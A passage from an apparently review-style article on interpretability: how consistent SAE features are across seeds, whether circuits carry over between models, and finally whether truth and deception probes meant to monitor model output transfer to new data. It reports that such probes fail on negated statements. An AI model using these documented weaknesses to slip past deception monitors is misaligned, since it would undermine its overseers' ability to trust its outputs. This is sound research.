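Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference between their results and the earlier ones to the earlier SAEs' smaller dictionaries and ReLU design. The design probably matters, since ReLU SAEs also overlapped more in their own comparison on GPT-2. Size is a weaker explanation, because Leask and colleagues' largest SAEs had 98,304 features, three times as many as the ones on Pythia 160M. Braun, Taylor and colleagues started with 46,080, although only about 26,000 were still in use after training in the SAE they examined most closely.

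The matching rule probably contributed too. Leask and colleagues compared only decoder vectors and let several features share a partner, which can only make a match easier.

Even together, these differences do not explain everything in the table. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs on the third layer of Pythia-70M, as did Lim and colleagues. By decoder similarity alone, Jedryszek and Crook found matches for under 10% of features, while Lim and colleagues found matches for 64%, even though they required a match in two other runs. One dictionary was twice as large as the other, but that seems unlikely to account for such a gap. Some other part of the training recipe must matter a great deal. Adding a small penalty on the SAE's weights raised Jedryszek and Crook's strict overlap from under 2% to about 35% of the features still in use. No single percentage therefore describes how much SAEs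 in general depend on their seeds.

Most of these figures may also be higher than they would be if the runs were fully independent. Paulo and Belrose kept the data in the same order in every run, as did Lim and colleagues, who warn that this probably makes the features easier to match.

### A collection of SAEs with one seed

Few researchers train their own SAEs for larger models. Many use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on every layer of its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, suggests looking for persistent features that can be matched across adjacent layers.

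Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features one-to-one between SAEs from different layers by minimising the differences between the SAEs' weights. They also had a language model compare the descriptions of matched features. From about the tenth layer on, many features had a similar counterpart in the next layer, and the similarity faded over about five layers.

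However, DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Adjacent layers have similar activations, because each layer adds its output to a running total. Two SAEs that start from the same weights and train on similar activations may learn the same features, even though many other sets were possible. With different seeds, fewer features might match. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

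Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and one result suggests it isn't the whole explanation. If the features had stayed close to their shared starting points, feature 500 in one layer would tend to match feature 500 in the next. But when Balagansky and colleagues paired features by number, they got much larger errors than with their matching method. The similar descriptions are also evidence that some concepts persist between layers. The shared seed casts more doubt on the proportion of features that persist than on whether any do.

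To estimate that proportion, researchers would need SAEs with different seeds for each layer, and at least two seeds for the same layer as a baseline. If two runs on one layer shared 42% of their features, for example, a 40% overlap between adjacent layers would suggest that almost nothing had changed.

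## Why do the features differ, and does it matter?

Different SAE runs may learn different features because training falls short of the best dictionary, in which case better methods could make the runs agree. Another possible explanation is that many dictionaries are equally good, so no amount of training will make the runs settle on the same one. Evidence supports both explanations.

### Possible causes

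Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the loss function. Training improves the random starting weights in small steps until no small step helps. The loss has many such stopping points, called local optima, and the starting weights influence which one a run reaches.

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which TopK SAEs must have the same features, apart from their order and scale. It requires that the SAEs reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations without error, and that no activation can be built from k features in two different ways. Real SAEs always leave some error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will have the same features.

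The encoder may add to the problem, because it has to estimate in a single pass how active every feature is. Choi, Lim and colleagues suspect in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) that the encoder's errors distort the decoder's training. They tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. In one case, they kept the trained decoder but worked out the best feature values for each activation separately, and the correlation with the true values rose from 0.83 to 0.98.

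Another possible cause is that concepts can be split more or less finely. In an image model, Choi and colleagues found one feature for golden retrievers in a dictionary of 3,072 features. A dictionary four times as large had six related features, for things like fur, tails and puppies. Two runs with dictionaries of the same size might split different concepts.

Song and colleagues used artificial data to test the effect of dictionary size. With 80 true features and a dictionary of 160, the SAEs learned directions very close to the true ones (an average similarity of 0.95), but different runs agreed less well with each other (0.77) because several learned features could represent the same true one. With 800 true features and a dictionary of only 80, similarity to the true features was 0.75 and agreement between runs was 0.60, since every run had to leave out most of the features.

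Rare concepts are the most likely to be left out. In a version of this experiment where some groups of features were more common than others, a group's share of the dictionary was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power of 1.4, so a group one-tenth as common as another got about 1/25 as much space. Real activations from Pythia-160M showed a similar pattern. The rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most common.

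Finally, a concept may occupy several dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B represents some concepts as curves or surfaces, such as a loop for the days of the week. An SAE has to cover such a shape with several straight directions, and there may be many equally good ways to place them.

Suppose a concept fills a plane evenly, and one run covers it with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point in the plane is a sum of positive amounts of two neighbouring directions. A second run finds the same arrangement rotated by 60°, with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°, which works equally well by symmetry. Each direction in the first run is 60° from the nearest one in the second, a cosine of 0.5. With the usual cut-off of 0.7, none of the three features counts as reappearing, even though both runs found the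 same plane.

A rotation of 60° is the worst case here. The cut-off corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so a random rotation would give all three features a match about three times in four. Chance matches are much rarer in spaces with many dimensions.

### How often does each feature come back?

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the activations after layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They then took one run as the anchor and compared its features with those of the other 95. For feature i, the estimated probability of reappearing is

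p̂ᵢ = Xᵢ / 95,

where Xᵢ is the number of other runs that contain a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. If the runs are independent, the standard error is at most √(0.25/95) ≈ 0.05. A comparison of just two runs would give only a yes or a no for each feature.

The average probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimated probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The stable share is 45% or 52%, and the unstable share 8% or 10%, depending on the table in the paper. All the runs used the same data in the same order, so these estimates reflect only the effect of changing the starting weights.

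The average p̂ is also the share of one run's features that have a match in another run, so it can be compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose first reported. The most likely reason it is so much higher is that Gerasimov and colleagues did not also require the encoder vectors to match.

Dictionary size may contribute, since Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries were twice as large. In a text-embedding model, Peng and colleagues found that 92% of features had matches across seeds with a dictionary of 512, 87% with 4,096 and 55% with 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many features active at once. But when Gerasimov and colleagues doubled their dictionary at layer 7, the share of stable features barely changed.

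The studies also examined different parts of different models. Paulo and Belrose used the output of an MLP in Pythia, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the running total that all of GPT-2's components add to. This could matter, but when Paulo and Belrose compared both places in GPT-2, the MLP outputs gave more overlap. They also trained on eight times as many tokens, which should have raised their figure. No study has changed these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so we don't know how much each contributes.

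### What do the unstable features do?

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Among features with accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. For example, one unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", and one stable feature responded to "no longer" and similar negated phrases.

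To see how much the features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the SAE's reconstruction. They compared removing N random stable features with removing 4N random unstable ones. The larger number more than makes up for the unstable features being active less often. Removing the unstable features made the reconstruction only slightly worse, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. They then put the altered reconstructions into GPT-2 in place of its own activations and measured how well it predicted the next token. Removing the stable features hurt its predictions far more than removing the unstable ones.

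These tests measure average performance over ordinary text. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 could determine what the model does on that token and still have almost no effect on the average. The results are good evidence that stable features account for most of the model's average performance on such text, but they don't show that every unstable feature is unimportant.

Unstable features are not just noise, either. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions among one run's unstable features described other runs' unstable features almost as well as its own. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features by their directions worked about equally well on another. Unstable features from different runs therefore seem to lie in the same region of activation space but point in different directions within it.

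This region is much larger than the plane in the example above. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions is spread over, counting a little-used dimension as less than one. Out of 768 dimensions, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with 620 for equally large sets of stable features. The unstable features are more concentrated, but they still occupy much of the space.

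Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs trained with different seeds nearly always found the 80, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain this. Twenty directions spread evenly around a plane are only 18° apart, so if every run had learned such a set, almost every feature would have had a close match. The SAEs probably mixed in directions from outside the plane or covered it unevenly. The example shows that features in a low-dimensional region can be unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove such regions cause the instability in real models.

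Lim and colleagues also found that features with many close neighbours were more likely to reappear in other runs. They had expected these features to be less stable, because different runs could arrange a crowded region in different ways. Crowding, measured as a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.82. The matches also seem genuine. Unlike the best match, a stable feature's second-best match in another run was almost never active on the same tokens. This is evidence against the idea that stable features match only because any direction in a shared region would match.

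Feature stability can help distinguish trained models from random ones when label scores do not. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that labels for SAE features from randomly initialised models often score about as well as labels for features from trained models, though the features from random models tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, labels could again score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

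### Can better training make SAEs agree?

Researchers have tried several ways to make features more consistent. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each feature's direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations, which keeps it from pointing in directions that don't occur in the data. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the features in a fixed order, so that the first few must reconstruct the activation as well as they can before later ones add detail. Choi and colleagues remove the encoder and compute the feature values separately for each activation during training.

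Gerasimov and colleagues pool features from several runs. They remove near-duplicates, keep the 16,384 features that reappear most often, and briefly train the resulting SAE. Earlier proposals for SAE ensembles joined the dictionaries, which keeps every feature but makes the combined dictionary larger with each run.

| Remedy | Tested on | Effect on agreement between seeds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
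| Archetypal SAE | An image model | Average similarity of 0.93, against 0.54 for TopK | Almost no loss of reconstruction |
| Ordered SAE | Gemma-2-2B | Better for roughly the first 1,000 of 4,096 features but worse overall, compared with another nested design | Slightly worse reconstruction |
| No encoder | Two image models and two small language models | Average similarity of 0.84, which is 18% above the average of six SAE designs and 2% above the best | More computation |
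| ReLU with an L1 penalty, instead of TopK | GPT-2 | 0.3% of features unstable, against 10% | Explains 83% of the variance, against 89% |
| Pooled features | GPT-2 | Mostly stable features | Several SAEs to train first |

The archetypal result is the most striking, but it may not carry over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text and could not get competitive reconstructions. Part of the gain might also come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, the dictionary starts as a fixed selection from a list of cluster centres, so runs that used the same list would have started from the same dictionary. The same problem affects comparisons between layers in Gemma Scope.

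Agreement can improve without a new method. On GPT-2, at the same reconstruction quality, 4% of features were unstable with JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, compared with 12% with TopK. The JumpReLU SAE had slightly more features active at once (93 instead of 80). Longer training also helps, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8% as Gerasimov and colleagues increased training to 10 billion tokens.

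Pooling preserved reconstruction quality. The pooled SAE did slightly better than an ordinary one on two standard tests, including one that measures how well its labels work, and slightly worse on two others. But the final training made some of its features less likely to reappear in other runs. This suggests that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction, and that training tends to bring them back.

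Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report agreement between seeds as routinely as reconstruction error, and Barez and colleagues make a similar recommendation. One reason is that runs that agree more also seem to be more accurate. Choi and colleagues used artificial data whose true features were known, and found a correlation of 0.90 between how well runs agreed and how well they recovered the true directions.

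But agreement could become misleading if researchers optimised for it alone. A method that ignored the data and always returned the same dictionary would score perfectly. When Choi and colleagues left out a penalty for redundant features, agreement on one image model rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but the dictionary contained more than 5,500 duplicates.

### What can a researcher claim about a feature?

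Seed dependence fits Paulo and Belrose's view that an SAE is one of many useful ways to divide up activations. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that several incompatible explanations often fit the same data, and that researchers should judge an explanation by how well it helps them predict and control the model. Song and colleagues reply that stable parts make even a merely useful division more useful. They accept features from a single run for exploration, but want claims about causes or safety to meet a stated standard of stability.

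The results on GPT-2 support a more optimistic view that the stable features capture most of what matters and researchers can largely ignore the rest. Ignoring the rest seems reasonable when studying how a model handles ordinary text. It is much riskier when trying to rule out a rare but dangerous behaviour, because rare features are less likely to be stable and contribute little to the averages in the masking tests.

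A single SAE can show that a direction in the model's activations responds to X, but not that the model itself treats this direction as a unit, which matters for the claim that "the model has a feature for X." Finding the feature again in a second run would help, since an unstable feature has at most about a 5% chance of reappearing. If another run would take too much compute, Lim and colleagues' method is a rough substitute. It combines crowding with five other statistics from a single SAE and predicts stability with an AUROC of 0.87. A version fitted on the smallest Pythia model also worked on larger ones (0.82 to 0.85). On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, but did worse than chance without rescaling.

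Seed dependence most weakens the claim that "the model has no feature for X." If a feature has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, five independent runs would all miss it 77% of the time, and it would take 59 runs to bring this below 5%. Even if the feature never appears, the model might still represent X, because the SAE could split X among several features or have no room for it. A probe trained on examples of X tests more directly whether the activations contain the information.

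A claim that a feature causes a behavior can be tested by intervening on the model, and the result remains valid whatever features another SAE learns. If adding a direction to the activations makes the model switch to French, it will still do so after someone trains a new SAE. However, researchers may then attribute the switch to different features.

In the plane example, the first run's direction at 0° is the sum of the second run's directions at 60° and 300°. Suppose the model switches to French when its activation points towards 0°. In the first run, one feature accounts for the whole effect, and removing it leaves none of the activation's component along 0°. In the second run, two features are active, and removing either one leaves half of that component. A researcher who had only the second SAE might conclude that neither feature is necessary.

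Bhalla and colleagues add that changing a single feature can push the activation off the curve or surface that represents a concept, which may be why steering with individual features often works poorly. They recommend looking for groups of features that together describe the concept. A researcher with a second SAE can also repeat the intervention with the matching feature or group. Lim and colleagues point out that this check is necessary even when two features are active on the same tokens, because they may affect the model's behavior differently.

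## Does a finding in one model hold in another?

Many of the circuits and features described so far came from a single set of weights, such as GPT-2 small. Other researchers may apply such a finding to a model trained by the same recipe with a new seed, to another size or training stage in the same family, or to a different family with its own design and data. A new seed changes the least and a new family the most, so a finding that fails with a new seed is unlikely to hold across families.

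### The same recipe with a new seed

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one particular set of weights, from claims about the procedure that produced it. To let researchers test claims about the procedure, they trained BERT 25 times, changing the starting weights and the order of the training text. They also adapted the bootstrap to resample both seeds and test items. If scores vary between seeds with variance σ²_seed and between items with variance σ²_item, an average over n_s seeds and n_x items has a variance of roughly

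σ²_seed/n_s + σ²_item/n_x.

More test items shrink only the σ²_item part. With a single seed, a researcher can't even estimate the other part.

Runs with similar test scores can differ greatly on other examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies began from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier on top. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on sentences like those in the training data. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words although neither implies the other. Guessing would give 50% on these pairs.

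According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used sentence structure, while the others mostly ignored word order. The two groups also ended up in separate valleys of the loss function. A researcher who worked out how one copy does the task might therefore describe a strategy that many equally accurate copies don't use.

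Pythia has a more recent design than BERT, closer to that of current language models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten per size. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, as was the amount of linguistic information that probes could extract. The individual answers agreed less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

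κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found a value of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, this would mean that two runs gave the same answer 62.5% of the time. Small models guess a lot, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden jumps in their training loss and unusually low scores, but none of the 40 smaller models were. A researcher who picked one of the ten at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier. The 95% Wilson interval for the true rate of outliers at this size is 6% to 51%.

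These models are tiny by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, but that team has not released them, so outsiders can't search them for circuits.

### Do individual neurons recur?

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. For each neuron (a single unit inside an MLP) in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. Searching so many candidates produces some high correlations by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons to get an "excess correlation". If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 and its best correlations with random mixtures average 0.2, its excess correlation is 0.6.

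"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" counts a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, while acknowledging that no cut-off is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and was 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The models may still share more than a few percent of their knowledge, because the same information could be spread across neurons differently in each model.

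The few universal neurons usually had clear meanings. For 18 of the 26 letters, for example, a neuron responded most to the letter itself and next most to tokens beginning with it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which followed five GPT-2 runs through training, found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

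Some broader patterns recurred across seeds even though most individual neurons did not. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related tokens became more common in the second half of the network. Near the very end, neurons that lower such probabilities became more common than these. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, so a claim about kinds of neurons and their rough location can hold in another model family.

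### What can five matching seeds establish?

Suppose a team finds a certain kind of attention head in all five of the seeds it examines. If a proportion p of all runs of this recipe have the head, the chance of finding it in five out of five is p⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.55. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least about 55% of runs have the head. (This is a one-sided limit, since the team only wants to know how low the rate could be.)

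| Seeds examined, all with the head | Lowest plausible share of runs with the head |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 29 | 90% |

Five seeds are still a useful check. If half of all runs lacked the head, the team would find it in all five only 3% of the time.

These limits apply only to the recipe that the team sampled. For a claim about architectures, five seeds of one architecture count as a single sample, so the table's first row applies. Even 5% is generous, because it assumes that the team drew the architecture at random. The 36 Pythia models, nine seeds at each of four sizes, all share a developer and a dataset.

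### Different algorithms for the same sum

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can compare hundreds of them. A popular test is modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 10 + 3 = 1. Most of the studies below used 59 numbers instead of 12.

Earlier work had found a network that places each number on a circle and adds the two angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Clock algorithm and describes a second one, Pizza, which uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-number dial, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all make 4. The halfway points for 1 + 3 and 12 + 4 lie towards 2, and the one for 6 + 10 lies on the opposite side, towards 8. All three are on the same line through the centre, and that line identifies the answer. Pizza fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their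 halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. The networks mostly get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

The two algorithms give slightly different scores to each possible answer c. With w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k sets the spacing on the circle, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both algorithms give the right answer the highest score, but Pizza's score also depends on the distance between a and b. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Networks tended to use Pizza when their attention was fixed or nearly fixed, and Clock when they could learn where to attend. The point at which they switched depended on the network's width. A researcher who had studied only one of these networks would have had no reason to suspect that another might use a different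 algorithm.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles by the team's strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Differences in training or in the criterion for a circle could explain the discrepancy, but the 34% figure is a reason not to assume that any given network uses circles.

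Two papers from 2025 argue that the algorithms are not really different. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each group of neurons similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and combining the groups identifies the right one. They found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers.

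Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by the circle each neuron responds to and plotted each group's activity. In both networks, the activity formed nearly the same flat disc, the shape expected from Pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two types were also very similar, though not statistically identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

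However, the outputs of Zhong and colleagues' two example networks depended on the distance between a and b to very different degrees. Whether this makes them two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed the description is. A more abstract description covers more networks but predicts less about each. For instance, "the network combines several circles" applies to both example networks but leaves out that one of them relies on the circles with k = 3, 17 and 44.

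Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) drew a similar distinction in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Each rearrangement can be written as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. There are several basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations. The researchers concluded that all their networks multiplied such matrices, but 50 networks that differed only in their seed used different representations, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues call the shared method weak universality. They reject strong universality, which would require the same features and circuits in every network.

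Researchers disagree even about the method these networks share. Stander, Yu and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), explain such networks in terms of cosets, equal-sized blocks that divide up the set of rearrangements. Their explanation fits all the evidence that Chughtai and colleagues reported, as well as observations that the matrix explanation doesn't predict, such as most neurons responding to whole cosets. Both explanations fit the original measurements in every run, so settling the question took a different kind of measurement, and running more seeds could not have done it.

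### Larger models and longer training

Circuits in language models have been fairly consistent across model sizes and training stages. Tigges and colleagues traced several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024). For the indirect-object task, individual components changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components. Once a model had learned a task, the set of components in its circuit tended to stabilize, although it sometimes changed substantially late in training. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a circuit from a small model can be informative about larger ones.

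All these models come from one family with the same training data, so the results are only weak evidence about other families, where details may differ. For example, wording affected the indirect-object circuits that Franco and colleagues found in Pythia-160M but had no clear effect on those in GPT-2 small. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, are a better candidate for a mechanism shared across families. Researchers have found them in a wide range of language models.

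### Trott's five axes

These studies compare models in different ways, so "the same circuit" can mean several things. Trott proposes five axes along which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

- Functional: they do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at similar points in training.
- Positional: they occupy similar layers, either by number or by relative depth.
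- Relational: they connect to other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. If A(i, j) is the share of attention that a head gives to token j when processing token i, its score on a text of n tokens is

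R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), with i running from 2 to n.

Trott calculated this score for every head in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, at 16 points during training. The heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The curves of the highest score over time had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores in larger models.

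The correlations are less impressive than they look, because 11 of the 16 measurements come from step 512 or earlier, before most of the rise. Suppose two models both score 0 at those 11 points and 0.9 at the last four, but at step 1,000 one scores 0.1 and the other 0.8. Their curves would still have a correlation of 0.91. The measurements show that the heads emerge within the same broad period, but are too widely spaced to compare the timing precisely.

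The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and there was little agreement between model sizes. Rivière and Trott report a similar result in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which examines how Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words. This ability developed similarly across seeds of the smallest model, but the layer containing the most important heads varied.

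The other studies bear on all five axes, though unevenly:

| Axis | Evidence that findings carry over | Evidence that they may not |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Tigges and colleagues: the same algorithm across Pythia sizes and training | McCoy and colleagues: equally accurate runs that generalize differently |
| Developmental | Trott: similar timing across seeds and sizes | Chughtai and colleagues: seeds learn representations in different orders |
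| Positional | Gurnee and colleagues: the most similar neurons tend to be at similar depths | Rivière and Trott: the key heads are in different layers |
| Relational | Induction heads, which work together with 1-back heads | Few direct tests |
| Configurational | Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues: the same disc in Clock and Pizza networks | The same paper: a different shape in a third kind of network |

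In a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott calls the functional axis the most important, but the test of 1-back heads did not cover it. Trott measured only where the heads attend. Finding out what they contribute would require an intervention, such as disabling them. Trott also suggests testing models trained on other languages and investigating what makes a head specialize.

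### The case for studying one model

A company checking one model before release doesn't need to study models trained from other seeds, because nobody will use them. In Sellam and colleagues' terms, a claim about the safety of the released model concerns the artifact rather than the training procedure. The results on BERT strengthen this argument. If equally accurate runs can use different strategies, examining another run is a poor substitute for examining the one in use.

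Trott accepts this point for research that only describes individual models, and quotes a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues. They wrote that if models mostly had different circuits, researchers would have to concentrate on "a handful of models of particular societal importance" and hope that these stopped changing every year.

When a developer trains a model further or replaces it, researchers have to ask whether the old findings still hold. Tigges and colleagues saw some circuits change late in training, which is a reason to check even when the new model is just a further-trained version of the old one. Trott considers the objection that generalizability is less of a worry if automated searches make such checks easy, but replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how models resemble each other. They would also need to repeat the searches on each model, since a single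 search can return an unstable list of edges.

Even a study of one model usually relies on generalization, because researchers tend to use methods they developed on other models. Someone who trusts a probe on a deployed model because it worked on three others assumes that the method carries over. They would rely less on that assumption if they tested the method on the deployed model, for example by checking its predictions against interventions on that model's activations.

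## Do truth and deception probes work outside their training data?

A company could train a probe on examples of honest and dishonest text, then run it on everything its model writes. Users will raise subjects the training examples did not cover, so the probe is useful only if it transfers, meaning it also works on data unlike its training data. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found probes that score almost perfectly on one dataset and poorly on another, including some that rank false answers as more honest than true ones.

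### How researchers train a truth probe

Training starts with simple statements, each labelled true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used templates to generate statements such as these:

- "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false)
- "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'." (true)
- "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false)

A language model reads each statement, and the researcher saves the activation h at one layer and one token position, often the final full stop. A linear probe has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector θ, and a constant b. Its score for the statement is θ·h + b, which the logistic function converts into a probability:

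p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ·h + b))).

Training looks for the θ and b that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(θ·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A true statement with a score of 3 adds only 0.05 to the sum, while a false statement with the same score adds 3.05. The last term discourages large weights.

A high score on the training statements is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, one of the models Marks and Tegmark studied, an activation has 5,120 entries. Their city dataset has only 1,496 statements, so a linear probe could fit almost any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore hold back some statements, often a fifth, and test the probe on those.

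This rules out memorisation, but the held-back statements come from the same template as the others, so anything that correlates with truth in that template will help the probe. One candidate is the likelihood the model assigns to the text. In LLaMA-2-70B, likelihood has a correlation of 0.85 with truth for the city statements. For their negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that measured only likelihood would do well on held-back city statements and badly on negated ones.

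To test whether truth probes only detect how likely text is, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on likely and unlikely text that stated no facts. These probes accurately separated true from false statements on some datasets, including the Spanish translations, where likelihood and truth have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on others, especially those where the correlation is negative.

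### Negated statements

The first large test, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), used 6,084 statements on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. It tested each probe on a topic that was not in that probe's training data. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. The probes were small neural networks, but later work found that linear probes do about as well. The statements varied in topic, but few contained a negation.

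In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for a larger LLaMA model. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts, depending on the layer, but 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

The probes' scores on the negated sentences must have been partly reversed. Probes that found nothing useful in those sentences would have been about 50% accurate. A badly placed cut-off can't explain the below-50% accuracy either, because about half of the statements were true, so a probe that ranked them well would get at least half right with any cut-off. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Although the probes could now learn from the positive version of every test statement, their accuracy on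 the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

Marks and Tegmark had more success with larger models and cleaner data. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Training on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer.

They also tested whether the model uses the directions that the probes found. They fitted each direction to the city statements and their negations, then added it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false translations. The logistic direction moved the model's output 33% of the way towards its output for true translations. A simpler direction, the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, moved it 85% of the way. The two probes classified the translations about equally well, so similar accuracy doesn't mean that two probes have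 found the same thing. All these models belong to one family, and the statements were so uncontroversial that a probe for "widely believed" would have done as well as a probe for "true".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation for the trouble with negation. In their account, truth occupies two dimensions. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

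h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

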